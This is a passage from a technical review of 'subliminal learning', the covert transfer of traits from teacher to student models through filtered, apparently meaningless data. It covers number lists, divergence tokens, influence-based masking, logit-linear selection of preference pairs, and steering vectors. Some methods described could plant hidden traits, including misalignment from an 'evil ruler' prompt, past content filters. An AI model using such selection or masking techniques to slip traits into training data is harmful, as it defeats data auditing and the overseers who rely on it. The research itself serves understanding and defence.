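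The same network shows why the student might not need to start from the same weights as the teacher. If the student's shared weights start at (1, 2) instead of (0, 0), the auxiliary head (1, 0) can correct only the first weight, so the student ends at (0.5, 2) with a class output of 2.5. With a second auxiliary output, whose head is (0, 1), matching both outputs takes the student to the teacher's weights, (0.5, 0.5), from any starting point.

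In a real network with $d$ hidden units in its last layer and $m$ auxiliary outputs, a student with random hidden layers can match the teacher's representation only along the $m$ directions that the auxiliary head reads. The teacher separates the digits by pushing each image's representation along the class head's row for that digit. Roughly $m/d$ of this push lies along directions the student can match, and the rest of the student's representation is noise for classifying digits. With 256 hidden units, this fraction is about 4% for 10 auxiliary outputs and about 20% for 50. The theory therefore predicts that students with random hidden layers need many auxiliary outputs.

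The explanation must also account for why the teacher's class head stays close to its starting point. Early in training, the representations of different digits are mixed together, so the head gets no consistent push in any direction, while each representation gets a clear push along its own digit's row of the head. By the time the digits have separated, each row is pushed mostly along its own direction, which lengthens it without turning it much.

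### Redrawing one part at a time

New random weights in the first hidden layer, the second, or both made transfer less efficient, but enough auxiliary outputs restored it. New random weights in the auxiliary head suppressed most of the transfer, and adding outputs did not restore it. With new random weights in the class head, the students stayed at chance however many auxiliary outputs there were.

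The class-head result follows from a short proof. When a class head is drawn at random, every ordering of the same rows is equally likely. Averaged over all these orderings, the student assigns each image to the right digit one time in ten, even if its representation is perfect. Results from one seed are not enough evidence, because a single student can beat chance by luck. If it separates the digits well and its random head happens to put two of the ten labels in the right place, it scores about 20%.

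Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, ran a similar test with only three auxiliary outputs. Replacing the weights of the whole output layer ended the transfer. Replacing only the weights of the auxiliary rows lowered the result by 26.3 percentage points, which they interpret as a channel that stays partly open. But from their baseline of 42.3%, that drop would leave about 16%, hardly more than the 15.2% they treat as chance elsewhere in the same experiment. Their numbers seem to me closer to those of Brockers and colleagues than their wording suggests.

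Students with a frozen input layer reached 15.2% accuracy. Students with a frozen output layer reached 38.2%, which is within the noise of the baseline. So transfer requires matching output layers but doesn't require training them.

Chauhan and Shah also raised the teacher's learning rate from 0.001 to 0.01. The teacher's accuracy fell only from 96.2% to 94.8%, but the student's fell from 49.9% to 10.4%. The auxiliary outputs still contained 1.79 bits of information about the digit, compared with 1.84 at a learning rate where transfer worked, so information in the outputs is evidently not enough for transfer. They attribute the failure to the teacher's drift away from the shared starting weights. A class head that had turned too far would produce the same failure, and this experiment can't separate the two explanations because the whole teacher drifted at once.

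Drifting heads also explain much of the collapse in networks with a very wide last hidden layer. Brockers and colleagues find that the useful signal in the auxiliary head's gradient grows in proportion to the number of noise images $N$, while the random part grows with $\sqrt{dN}$, so in a wide enough layer the random part is larger and rotates the head. Freezing the student's auxiliary head slowed the collapse considerably, whereas freezing the teacher's class head had little effect. Some of the drop remained even with both heads frozen.

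### Scarce and plentiful signals

Using more noise images can make up for much of a shortage of auxiliary outputs, but the reverse works poorly. When all starting weights were shared and each epoch used only 1,000 noise images, accuracy levelled off at about 29% as the number of outputs rose into the thousands.

The most striking result came from an experiment with 500 auxiliary outputs and a million noise images per epoch. The teacher and student shared their heads but had independent random hidden layers. The experimenters froze the teacher's class head and the student's auxiliary head to prevent drift. The students averaged 96.82% and their teachers 96.86%.

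This shows that shared hidden weights are unnecessary, but the setup is very different from one with three meaningless outputs. The 500 auxiliary outputs completely determine the 256-number representation they are computed from. Because the teacher's class head was frozen, its ten class logits are fixed linear combinations of those outputs, plus constants. A student that matches the auxiliary outputs therefore matches the class logits too. It is still surprising that matching the teacher on noise carries over so well to digits.

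The result is also hard to reconcile with the same paper's statement that good accuracy requires both a shared initialization and a shared auxiliary head. That statement can be true only when the signal is limited.

Transfer also occurred when the teacher and student shared only their heads and the student had one hidden layer more or fewer, or was a convolutional network with nearly as many weights as the teacher (337,620 against 337,684). It was much weaker than when the two networks shared all their initial weights. Narrow students could not reproduce the teacher's outputs, while very wide ones fitted the noise they trained on but did worse on fresh noise. On EMNIST, which includes handwritten letters as well as digits, student accuracy fell much faster than teacher accuracy as the number of classes rose towards 47, because distinguishing more classes requires more of the representation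 and the auxiliary head transmits only a limited amount of it.

### Damaging a head by degrees

Replacing a head is a drastic change, so Brockers and colleagues also added random noise of adjustable strength to the weights of one head before the student's training. For the auxiliary head, they derived an upper limit on how well the student's first updates can still line up with the teacher's movement:

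$$\cos_{\text{damaged}} \le \frac{\cos_{\text{intact}}}{\sqrt{1+r^2}},$$

where $r$ is the standard deviation of the added noise divided by that of the head's original weights. If the two are equal, at most 71% of the alignment survives. The measured alignment followed this limit well in the first hidden layer but fell faster in the second. Extra outputs or noise images cannot fully make up for the damage, because a distorted head misdirects the student in the same way on every input and the error doesn't average out.

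A damaged auxiliary head can partly recover because the student's training updates it. Each of its rows is in effect a linear regression that predicts one of the teacher's outputs from the student's representation. If the student's hidden layers still resemble the teacher's, the row that predicts best is close to the teacher's own row, so training moves the damaged row back towards it. This does not happen when the hidden layers are random. The theory predicts that a student with new hidden layers and a new auxiliary head will learn a rotated version of the representation, which its class head cannot use.

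The class head gets no gradient, so training can't repair damage to it. Small amounts of damage change the answer only for images whose two highest logits were already close, and the loss of accuracy grows with the square of the noise strength. Students that were more accurate to begin with have larger gaps between their logits and tolerate more damage.

### Is a shared start a strict prerequisite?

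Li and colleagues say that transfer requires a shared initialisation, and cite a student that scored 9.52% after learning from a teacher with a different one. But that teacher's hidden layers, auxiliary head and class head all differed from the student's, and the mismatched class head is enough to explain the failure. The same is true of Madl's students with differently initialised teachers. The kernel derivation shows that a shared initialisation produces alignment, but doesn't rule out other ways of producing it.

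| Study | What teacher and student share | Auxiliary outputs | Noise images per epoch | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitkana and Arora | All starting weights | 3 | 60,000 | 55.28% |
| Li and colleagues | All starting weights | 20 | – | 75.16% |
| Li and colleagues | Nothing | 20 | – | 9.52% |
| Brockers and colleagues | Heads only | 500 | 1,000,000 | 96.82% |

The experiments differ in regime more than they contradict one another. With three auxiliary outputs and 256 hidden units, only about 1% of the class signal would reach a student that shared only the heads with its teacher. That student would probably stay near chance, so shared initialization would look necessary. With 500 outputs, shared initialization makes almost no difference. The best case used 5,000 updates instead of 300, but it also changed the number of outputs and froze two heads, so it is unclear how much the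 longer training contributed.

A direct test would take little compute. The network of Li and colleagues has 20 auxiliary outputs for 100 hidden units, so about a fifth of the signal should get through. If a student that shares only the heads with its teacher beats chance in that network, "strict prerequisite" is too strong even for their own setup.

### When the student matches a real task

The auxiliary head carries a lot of information because its outputs are random readings of the whole representation. Zhang and Chen compared it with a narrower channel, in which the student matches the teacher's digit logits and the hidden trait is a swap of two clothing labels. They ran both tests on classical networks and on simulated quantum neural networks.

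The quantum network encodes an image in the state of ten qubits, applies a series of adjustable gates to neighbouring qubits, and measures some of them. The logarithms of the outcome probabilities serve as logits. Measuring four qubits gives 16 outcomes, ten for the digits and six auxiliary. Students trained to match their teachers' six auxiliary outputs on noise reached 95–97% of the teachers' accuracy, and all but the narrowest classical networks came similarly close.

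On the digit logits the architectures parted. The quantum student picked up 95% of the teacher's label swap, compared with 41% for the narrow classical network and practically nothing for the convolutional ones. To explain the difference, Zhang and Chen calculated how much of the relevant weight change is visible in the matched outputs:

$$\chi = \frac{g \cdot \Delta\theta_{\text{visible}}}{g \cdot \Delta\theta_{\text{swap}}}.$$

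Here $\Delta\theta_{\text{swap}}$ is the weight change that the swap caused in the teacher, $\Delta\theta_{\text{visible}}$ is the part of that change that can be reconstructed from the digit logits, and $g$ is the direction in weight space that most affects the swap. Over all 5,000 digit images the student trained on, $\chi$ was 0.95 for the quantum network and 0.45 for the narrow classical one, close to the observed transfer.

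They suggest that the quantum gates spread every change across all the outputs, while classical networks can keep tasks apart. A simpler explanation, which fits the head-compatibility theory, may be that the quantum network has no separate heads, so its teacher has no weights that affect clothing alone. The smaller convolutional network has 390 weights, 340 of them in the output layer, and half of those affect only the clothing logits. A teacher can store much of the swap in those clothing weights without changing the digit logits, and the student keeps its old clothing head. Size is unlikely to explain the difference, since the quantum network's 540 weights fall between the convolutional networks' 390 and 760.

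### One head for every task

To extend the theory to language models, Brockers and colleagues propose treating the vocabulary head as two parts: the rows for number tokens act as the auxiliary head, and the rows for animal words act as the class head. The analogy is reasonable, but it lacks the clean separation between heads that made the digit experiment informative. A language model's loss depends on probabilities across the whole vocabulary, so training on numbers also produces a small gradient for the "owl" row. If the head is trainable, that row can change, unlike the digit student's class head.

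The theory also explains little about the standard number experiment, in which teacher and student are copies of one model. Their heads match perfectly for every animal, so compatibility cannot explain why a preference for cats transfers but one for dolphins doesn't. The warning about wide layers doesn't apply directly here either. Brockers and colleagues expect problems with transfer somewhere above 1,000 dimensions in the digit setting, yet Qwen2.5-7B, which has 3,584, passes on its preference for cats.

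The evidence that the vocabulary head matters is better for single-word preferences. Madl trained teachers to favour one word, then left that word out of the student's loss. In Pythia-410M, a small open model, the student's probability for the word still rose from less than 0.01% to about 50%, and freezing the head made no difference. He then edited the word's row in the trained student's head to remove its overlap with the rows of similar words. The probability fell below 0.1%, while a random edit of the same kind had no effect. As with the digit student's class head, what the hidden layers had learned affected the output only when the head had a suitable row.

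But the resemblance between those rows comes from pretraining, and separately trained models can develop similar patterns, whereas two random digit heads match only if someone copies one from the other. These similar patterns may partly explain why Tang and colleagues found transfer between language models with different starting weights and architectures. When Madl instead passed a trait through random readings of a language model's hidden layers, transfer was weak and again depended on a shared start.

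Transfer may also require different internal changes in the digit network than in the language models. Blank and colleagues trace animal preferences in language models to a single direction in the residual stream. They tested the nearest equivalent in the digit network by training only the student's biases, the constants added at each layer, and the student's accuracy stayed near 10%.

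## Statistical traces in the training tokens as the carrier

The explanations so far attribute the transfer to the weights that teacher and student share, but other researchers look for the cause in the training data. In the number experiment, the teacher's preference for owls must have changed which tokens it wrote, and learning those tokens must strengthen the student's preference for owls. They disagree about which tokens do this and how few are enough.

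### Entangled tokens

Zur, Loftus and colleagues, in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, proposed in 2025 that the link runs through the model's output head. A token's logit is the inner product of its row in the head with the final residual stream. Qwen2.5-7B has more than 150,000 tokens but only 3,584 numbers per row, so the rows can't all be at right angles to one another, and unrelated tokens end up with overlapping rows. Suppose the residual stream shifts by a small amount $\varepsilon$ along the row for "owl". The logit for "087" then changes by

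$$\varepsilon\; w_{087}\cdot w_{\text{owl}}.$$

A shift along the row for "087" changes the logit for "owl" by exactly as much as a shift of the same size along the row for "owl" changes the logit for "087". Zur and colleagues call such pairs of tokens entangled. On their account, a teacher that loves owls gives "087" a slightly higher probability, so "087" appears more often than usual in the data, and a student that learns to write "087" more often also becomes more likely to write "owl".

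An animal's partner is the number to which the model assigns the highest probability when it is given the animal-loving system prompt and asked for its favourite animal. For owls this was 087. Its probability was very low, but the teacher writes about 30,000 numbers, enough for a small excess to show. Because this method uses the model's output probabilities instead of comparing rows, it would also detect links that the earlier layers create.

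Mentioning a number in a prompt can make a model more likely to name a particular animal, even without fine-tuning. When Zur and colleagues told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that it loved the number 087, "owl" went from a probability of 1% to being among the five most likely answers. With the number 23, the probability of "cat" rose from 1% to 90%. Such prompts worked for 12 of 18 animals, whereas fine-tuning on numbers had worked for 7. Both methods succeeded with bears, cats and penguins and failed with bulls, dogs and lions. For most animals, the numbers entangled with the animal were also more common in its training data than in the data for other animals.

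None of this shows that the entangled numbers cause the transfer. Zur and colleagues came closer to showing it when they prevented a GPT-4.1 nano teacher from generating any token with a probability below 5%. The success rate for owls fell from 60% to about 28%, so rare tokens contribute, but almost half of the effect remained. The best causal evidence for overlapping rows is Madl's edit to the output head, which concerned related words rather than an animal and a number.

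### Positions where teachers disagree

In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues looked for the positions in the data where the teacher's preference for cats changed the token it produced. They took lists generated by this teacher and, at each position, checked which token teachers with other favourite animals would have produced after the same preceding tokens. At most positions, all the teachers would have produced the same token. The positions where they differed, which the researchers call divergence tokens, made up about 5–18% of the data. The researchers used the other teachers only to find these positions and never trained the student on their output.

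The researchers then masked some tokens from the loss. A masked token still serves as context for later ones, but the student gets no gradient for predicting it. Students usually still acquired the trait when trained only on the divergence tokens, but acquired little or none of it when trained only on the remaining tokens, which were the large majority.

The failure of the remaining tokens was almost guaranteed by how they were selected, since a number that every teacher would have written can't distinguish a love of cats from a love of owls. But teachers can agree on the most likely number while giving it different probabilities, and those differences evidently carried little of the trait. The success of the divergence tokens is more informative because it shows that the student doesn't need most of the data.

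Schrodi and colleagues also tested three rival explanations:

- If particular numbers carry the trait simply by being frequent, shuffling the numbers among the teacher's answers should do no harm, because it leaves every count unchanged. Cloud and colleagues had already found that it sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, and Schrodi and colleagues found the same in Qwen and Gemma.
- If entangled numbers carry the trait, removing them from the data should weaken it. Transfer survived their removal.
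- If the trait leaks out through thousands of random draws, which together reveal the teacher's probabilities, it should disappear under greedy decoding, where the teacher always writes its most likely token. Transfer survived this too.

The last two results show that transfer requires neither entangled numbers nor random sampling, both of which Zur and colleagues had suggested were part of the mechanism. Both may still contribute. The fall from 60% to 28% suggests that rare tokens help when present, and removing the most strongly entangled numbers leaves all the weakly entangled ones in place.

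Greedy decoding can let the trait through even though it discards everything about the probabilities except which is highest. Suppose the next number is 7 with probability 41% and 3 with probability 40%. If a cat-loving prompt lowers the probability of 7 by two points and raises that of 3 by two, 3 becomes the most likely number. A very small change in the teacher then changes a whole token in the student's training data.

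The example also shows why shuffling is so destructive. The 3 is evidence of a love of cats only when it follows those particular numbers, so moving it removes the evidence. Schrodi and colleagues found other results that fit this reading. Rewording the prompts mostly suppressed the effect, as did mixing data from a Qwen and a Gemma teacher that loved the same animal. They also report that fine-tuning a single early layer is enough for transfer, which is evidence more about the path through the network than about the data.

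### How much the frequencies carry

Later evidence partly revives the idea that number frequencies carry the trait. In October 2026 Tang and colleagues built synthetic data that preserved only how often the teacher wrote each number. They counted how often each number came first in 10,000 answers by a teacher fine-tuned to love an animal. They then took number lists written by the untuned model and replaced every number with an independent draw from those counts, so that no number depended on the prompt or on the numbers before it.

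In Pythia-160M, a small open model, a student trained on the real lists of a dog-loving teacher gave "dog" an average probability of 0.730 on sentences such as "My favorite animal species is the". A student trained on the synthetic lists gave it 0.459, and the control student gave it 0.011. The synthetic lists kept 62% of the transfer. Across four animals and three versions of the model, this share ranged from 40% to 92%. In four versions of OLMo-1B, another open model, the share for a love of elephants was only 5–36%.

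Transfer depends on which numbers are frequent, not only on how uneven the counts are. When Tang and colleagues randomly reassigned the same frequencies among numbers of the same length, transfer fell almost to the control level in five of six comparisons. They also found that the signal could be diluted, since a single number drawn from the teacher's counts had more effect alone than when nine numbers from the untuned model followed it.

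These percentages seem to contradict the shuffling experiments because the Pythia teachers wrote very short lists. They had learned to name an animal and then stop, and they did the same with numbers. The five teachers in the main comparison averaged only 1.0–1.2 numbers per answer at the end of pretraining, and a list of one number has no order for shuffling to destroy. The synthetic lists contained about ten numbers, so they gave the student ten draws from the teacher's counts for every one in the real data. With a single draw per list, the share for dogs in Pythia-160M fell from 62% to 29%. Twelve other teachers, chosen because they wrote longer lists, kept only 11% even with the full synthetic lists, which is close to what the shuffling experiments would suggest.

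List length explains only part of the result. Tang and colleagues repeated the test with somewhat earlier pretraining checkpoints of Pythia-160M, and about half of the transfer survived across the same twelve ways of training a teacher. The share varied widely with the teacher's checkpoint and much less with the student's. In OLMo, the strong teachers also wrote mostly one number per answer, yet little of the transfer survived. A single number has no order to lose, so the synthetic data probably destroyed the link between the number and its prompt.

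That link also matters in Pythia. The prompts contained 10 to 20 random example numbers, the same for the teacher and the control, so the examples contain no information about dogs. When Tang and colleagues deleted them from the student's training data, average transfer after ten passes fell from 0.281 to 0.134. The student picks up more of the trait from the teacher's numbers when it also sees the context in which the teacher wrote them. Frequencies and context therefore both carry some of the trait, in proportions that vary by teacher, and the claim that the signal lies only in the sequence is too strong for these small models.

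### Animal words among the probabilities

When a student learns from the teacher's probabilities instead of its written tokens, the signal may be much easier to explain. In a second set of experiments by Tang and colleagues, the student wrote continuations of ordinary text, and a teacher with a preference for bears supplied its probabilities for every next token. The researchers excluded any continuation that mentioned an animal. But the teacher can give "bear" a raised probability where the student wrote something else, and filtering the text doesn't change that probability.

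To see how much this mattered, they limited the loss to the $K$ tokens that the teacher found most likely at each position, a set $S_K$:

$$\mathcal{L}_K = \sum_{v \in S_K} p_T(v)\,\big[\log p_T(v) - \log p_S(v)\big],$$

where $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. One might expect a shorter list to hide the trait, but in Pythia-160M transfer was strongest when $K$ was between 5 and 30. The teacher had tokens related to bears among its ten favourites more than a hundred times as often as the untuned model did.

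The loss may also help transfer the preference. It is lowest when the student gives each kept token the teacher's probability divided by the total probability of the kept tokens. If the teacher puts 80% of its probability on the ten kept tokens, including 2% on "bear", the student's target for "bear" is 2.5%, so dropping the other tokens exaggerates the preference.

Then they removed 43 tokens, the single-token spellings of ten animal names, from both models' outputs before computing the loss. With $K$ at 10, transfer dropped drastically. Some remained when teacher and student came from the same model, but almost none when a Pythia-160M teacher trained Pythia-410M. The remaining transfer may still have come through content related to bears, because the loss still included words with similar meanings.

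Most of the transfer in this experiment was therefore ordinary learning from the teacher's probabilities for animal names, which weren't visible in the text. This resembles the missing-digit experiment of Hinton and colleagues. The finding matters for anyone who distils models this way, but it can't explain the number experiment, in which the student is trained on neither the word "owl" nor the teacher's probability for it.

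### Random numbers without a teacher

In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (November 2026), Long and Paulo used no teacher. They took 19,990 requests to continue a list of numbers and filled in the answers with numbers drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 999. A student trained on all of these numbers showed no particular change in its favourite animal. Long and Paulo then trained a new student with some of the numbers masked from the loss.

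They chose the numbers by influence, an estimate of how far training on each number would push the model towards a given animal. For elephants, they computed the gradient of the loss for answering "elephant" to 50 questions about favourite animals, then subtracted the average of the corresponding gradients for 16 other animals. A number's influence is the inner product of this difference and the gradient of the loss on that number. This is the same gradient alignment as in the digit experiments, but measured for each token separately.

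| Numbers masked from the loss | Share of answers naming the elephant |
|---|---|
| None (model before training) | 0.17 |
| Random choice | 0.18–0.21 |
| 10% most opposed to elephants | 0.50 |
| 27% most opposed | 0.80 |
| 50% most opposed | 0.92 |
| 10% most favourable to elephants | 0.01 |

These figures are averages over five seeds for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. With 27% of the numbers masked, the figure for cats rose from 0.02 to 0.54 and the figure for wolves from 0.04 to 0.45, while the figure for snakes stayed below 0.1 and the one for polar bears barely changed.

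The random numbers contain no information about elephants. That information enters through the choice of what to mask, which uses the model's own gradients for the word "elephant", so the experiment doesn't show that a model can pick up a trait from nothing. It shows that almost any number pushes this model slightly towards or away from elephants, and that the pushes normally cancel. When Long and Paulo masked one tenth of the ranking at a time, the elephant rate climbed steadily from 0.01 to 0.50 as they moved from the most favourable tenth to the most opposed, and it crossed the random level near the middle.

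This steady climb need not conflict with the finding that a few divergence tokens account for all the transfer, because the two results concern different data. A teacher's prompt changes only some of the tokens the teacher writes, so only those tokens can be slanted towards its trait. In uniform random data, every number can be selected, so the small effect of each one can be used.

Long and Paulo say they are unsure why the method works. They computed the influence scores on a student that had already trained on all the random numbers. Scores computed on the untrained model still worked for lowering the elephant rate but were much worse at raising it, and the rate reached only about 0.25–0.28. This complicates the obvious first-order explanation, because the one-step theorem concerns gradients at the starting weights, and here those gradients did not predict the outcome of training well.

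### Weak correlations that add up

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer a general theory of how many tiny pushes could produce a trait. They ignore layers and weights and treat a model $M$ as a table of probabilities for a response $r$, given a system prompt $s$ and a user's prompt $p$. Their main hypothesis is that the logarithms of these probabilities are approximately inner products of two vectors:

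$$\log \Pr\nolimits_M[r \mid s, p] \approx \langle \phi(s),\, \psi(p, r)\rangle.$$

The vector $\phi(s)$ represents how the system prompt steers the model, and $\psi(p,r)$ represents how steering affects a given exchange. The table could need a separate number for every combination of texts, but earlier measurements by Golowich and colleagues suggest that vectors of about 10,000 dimensions reproduce most of the table. Untrained models lack this structure, which emerges during pretraining.

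Let $\phi(\varnothing)$ be the vector for an empty system prompt. The system prompt "You love owls" then corresponds to the direction $v = \phi(\text{owls}) - \phi(\varnothing)$ and changes the log-probability of any exchange $(p,r)$ by about $\langle v, \psi(p,r)\rangle$. This change is large for the answer "owl" to a question about favourite animals, and close to zero, but rarely exactly zero, for a list of numbers.

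An owl-loving teacher is more likely to write the lists that its prompt favours, so $\log \Pr[r \mid s,p] - \log \Pr[r \mid p]$ tends to be positive for the lists it writes. The average of this difference over the teacher's own responses is a KL divergence, which can't be negative and is positive whenever the prompt has any effect on the numbers.

Fine-tuning adds these contributions up. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, a set of lecture notes on the theory, Syla and Li (2026) state the assumption behind this step, which is that fine-tuning leaves the vectors $\psi$ roughly unchanged and mainly moves $\phi(\varnothing)$, in a direction that depends on the sum of $\psi(p_i, r_i)$ over the training examples. Suppose that each example has a component of 0.01 along the owl direction $v$ and a random remainder of length 1. A single example's vector is then almost perpendicular to $v$. After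 10,000 examples, the components along $v$ add up to 100, while the random remainders, which mostly cancel, add up to a vector of length about $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$. The sum is therefore only about 45 degrees from the owl direction.

If this is right, there should be nothing special about numbers or about a teacher that writes them. Any large dataset will contain examples that happen to lean slightly towards a trait, and someone could simply pick them out. Aden-Ali and colleagues did so with preference data, in which each prompt comes with a preferred response $r^+$ and a rejected one $r^-$. Training on such data raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Their method, logit-linear selection, gives each pair the score

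$$\Delta = \big(\log \Pr[r^+ \mid s,p] - \log \Pr[r^- \mid s,p]\big) - \big(\log \Pr[r^+ \mid p] - \log \Pr[r^- \mid p]\big).$$

The score is high if the system prompt widens the gap between the two responses. If $r^+$ is ahead by 2.0 without the prompt and by 2.3 with it, the score is 0.3. Under the hypothesis, the score equals the inner product of $v$ with $\psi(p,r^+) - \psi(p,r^-)$, so the pairs with the highest scores are those that point most strongly towards the trait. The method would also work on single responses, but the researchers expect it to be less effective because ordinary fine-tuning data tend to point together towards some other behaviour, whereas differences between two responses are more varied.

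The main experiments described in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (Shetty, 2026) used Tulu 2.5, a standard dataset for training helpful assistants. OLMo2-7B-Instruct scored the pairs, and the researchers kept the top tenth after removing examples directly related to the trait. For animals, they removed every example that mentioned the animal. When asked about personal budgeting, a student trained on the remaining pairs for elephants compared large unexpected bills to an elephant in the bushes. In another test, the system prompt required answers in a particular foreign language and the researchers kept only English examples, but students still answered in that language. A third prompt described an evil ruler, and students trained on the corresponding pairs gave more misaligned answers.

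*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* reports that the selected pairs also transferred the trait to students other than the model that had scored them, including students with different architectures. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirms that training on the selected pairs strengthened the trait compared with both the original model and a student trained on randomly chosen pairs.

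The preference pairs can still carry meaning after filtering removes every mention of elephants. Prose can be playful or show a taste for nature without naming an animal, and a system prompt about elephants may well favour such prose. Preference data therefore give much stronger evidence that weak correlations add up than that the correlations are meaningless.

### From a signal in the data to a general trait

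Finding the signal doesn't explain how it gives the student the trait. A student that trains on divergence tokens learns, for example, to write 3 instead of 7 after certain lists. The easiest way to do that might be to memorise those lists, and it isn't obvious why the student should also start mentioning cats in its stories. Masking, shuffling and frequency tests can't settle this, because they only show whether the trait appears when the data changes. Entanglement links "087" to "owl", but a link between two tokens does little to explain a preference that shows up in many kinds of answer.

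Under the log-linear theory, if fine-tuning mainly moves $\phi(\varnothing)$, the vector for an empty system prompt, the student can't store a habit about numbers separately, because the same vector affects every response. Any change to it that makes the owl-loving teacher's number lists more likely also changes the student's answers about animals, its stories and everything else it writes, by an amount that depends on how each responds to steering. Pretraining has already made the model easy to steer toward a love of owls, so training on the numbers only has to select that direction. For the preference-data version, Shetty proves that, under the theory's assumptions, the student's shifts on the selected pairs without a system prompt correlate with the shifts that the system prompt would have caused in the reference model.

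The reply also covers prompted teachers, because in the log-linear theory the prompt itself is the displacement. The shared-weights theorem gives no prediction for these teachers.

But the reply assumes much of what it needs to explain. It adopts the working hypothesis that $\psi$ stays fixed during fine-tuning while $\phi(\varnothing)$ moves, which nearly guarantees that the student will generalise instead of memorising. The theory also doesn't predict which traits will transfer. The sum of 10,000 number lists will have a positive inner product with many directions besides the owl direction, so the theory needs a further argument to explain why the student ends up preferring owls in particular, or why preferences for some animals transfer and others don't.

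Syla and Li claim that different models share roughly the same vectors $\psi$, and use this to explain why selected preference pairs work across models. If this held equally for numbers, the same random numbers should favour elephants in every model. But Long and Paulo found that the effective numbers differ between models, even between models trained by the same recipe with different seeds. The vectors may well be similar across models for prose, whose meaning every model has to learn, but largely accidental for lists of numbers. That would fit Tang and colleagues' finding that number lists usually transfer traits far less between different models than within one.

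The theory also doesn't explain what happens inside the network. It implies that the student behaves as if an invisible system prompt were always present, but a table of probabilities can't show which weights or activations produce this effect.

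## A single direction in the activations as the carrier

If a student behaves as though an invisible system prompt preceded every conversation, Blank and colleagues propose that the cause is a steering vector, a fixed direction in the residual stream that shifts behaviour towards a trait when added to the model's activations. Earlier research had found such directions for refusing requests and for whole personas. On this account, the teacher's prompt acts mainly by adding a steering vector, and the student learns to add a similar one without the prompt. They call this process steering vector distillation.

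### Measuring the two vectors

Let $h_{\text{ref}}(s,x)$ be the reference model's residual stream at some layer after it reads a system prompt $s$ and a number request $x$, and let $h_{\text{student}}(s,x)$ be the same for the trained student. The teacher vector and the student vector are averages over many requests:

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{ref}}(s_{\text{trait}},x) - h_{\text{ref}}(s_{\text{neutral}},x)\big],$$

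$$v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{student}}(s_{\text{neutral}},x) - h_{\text{ref}}(s_{\text{neutral}},x)\big].$$

The teacher vector compares one model under two prompts, and the student vector compares two models under one prompt. To compare their directions, Blank and colleagues read both at the marker that opens the model's reply, where the model has seen the request but not yet written a number. They then took the cosine of the angle between them:

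$$\cos(v_{\text{teacher}}, v_{\text{student}}) = \frac{v_{\text{teacher}}\cdot v_{\text{student}}}{|v_{\text{teacher}}|\,|v_{\text{student}}|}.$$

Averaged over layers, this cosine rose steadily during the first 1,000 training steps for every trait tested. For a control student, it stayed at about 0.1.

Even a cosine of 0.1 is well above chance, since two random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of around ±0.017. This is probably because all these vectors come from number requests and so share something unrelated to the trait. Blank and colleagues therefore subtracted the average over all traits from each vector. The teacher and student vectors for the same trait were still closely aligned, while the cosines between vectors for different traits were mostly near zero.

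### Adding and removing the vectors

An aligned vector could still be a by-product of training and have no effect on behaviour. Blank and colleagues tested this with four interventions, two while the teacher generated its data and two on the student. They ran all four with prompted teachers, and again with a Qwen teacher fine-tuned on 400 questions and answers to prefer cats.

| Intervention | Prompted teacher | Fine-tuned teacher |
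|---|---|---|
| Add the teacher vector to the reference model, let it write the data, then train a student | Clear transfer | 50% of the preference |
| Remove the teacher vector while the teacher writes the data | Nearly all transfer gone | No transfer |
| Add the student vector to the untrained reference model | Clear rise in the trait | 58% of the preference |
| Remove the student vector from the trained student | More than half the trait gone | More than 80% of the preference gone |

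The last test with prompted teachers replaced the student's component along the vector with the reference model's component along the same vector. This undoes only what fine-tuning changed in that direction, whereas deleting the component could push the activations outside their normal range.

The second test is the most persuasive. Removing just one direction from the teacher's activations, while keeping its cat-loving prompt, stops its numbers from passing on the preference. The student results are more mixed. In Qwen, adding the student vector doesn't reproduce the full preference for cats, and removing it leaves a substantial part of the preference in place. Blank and colleagues accept this and don't claim that the vector explains the whole effect.

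The researchers also chose the layer and strength separately for each test. To generate data with Qwen, they took the teacher vector from layer 23 and added it at three times its measured size. For the removal test, they took it from layer 20 and removed it at every layer. Such tuning is common in steering work, but the effects may be larger than a vector fixed in advance would produce.

The pattern held across different ranks and scales of the LoRA update, when the teacher wrote computer code, and when a Llama teacher with a preference for tigers paraphrased ordinary text. It did not hold in the digit network, where bias-only training failed. A bias adds the same amount for every image, which is enough to store a fixed preference but apparently not a skill such as telling a 3 from an 8.

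### How meaningless numbers can specify a direction

A prompted teacher differs from the student in its activations rather than its weights, but the algebra of the shared-weights theorem carries over to activations. Suppose the teacher adds a small vector $v$ to the residual stream, and the student adds an adjustable vector $u$ that starts at zero. Let $g$ be the gradient of the log-probability of the next token with respect to the residual stream. To first order, the student's expected training step is $\Delta u = \eta\,\mathbb{E}[g g^\top]\,v$, so

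$$v\cdot\Delta u = \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(g\cdot v)^2\big] \ge 0.$$

The student's step never has a negative component along the teacher's vector $v$, and the component is positive whenever $v$ affects the tokens in the data, even if $v$ has no meaning.

Blank and colleagues confirmed this with teachers steered by random vectors. Students trained on these teachers' numbers learned to shift their activations in a direction similar to the teacher's vector, with a cosine above 0.5 within 1,000 steps, and became better at predicting text from the steered teacher. The same happened with vectors for styles such as pirate speech and Shakespearean English. But the student's behaviour changed recognisably only if adding the vector to the untrained model already produced a recognisable trait. Students learned the vectors for baby talk and Gen Z slang as reliably as the others but picked up little of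 the style, and these vectors had little effect on the teacher's own prose either.

A model with only two numbers in its residual stream shows how a trait can pass through unrelated data. Suppose the teacher's prompt adds (1, 1) to the stream. When the model is asked about its favourite animal, its preference for "cat" rises by the sum of the two numbers, so the prompt raises it by 2. After one list of numbers, the model's preference for 3 over 7 rises by a tenth of the first number in the stream. After another list, its preference for 5 over 8 rises by a tenth of the second. The prompt therefore raises both of these preferences by 0.1. A student that matches both increases must also add (1, 1), which raises its preference for "cat" by 2, although its data never mentioned cats. A student trained only on the first list would learn (1, 0), and its preference for "cat" would rise by 1.

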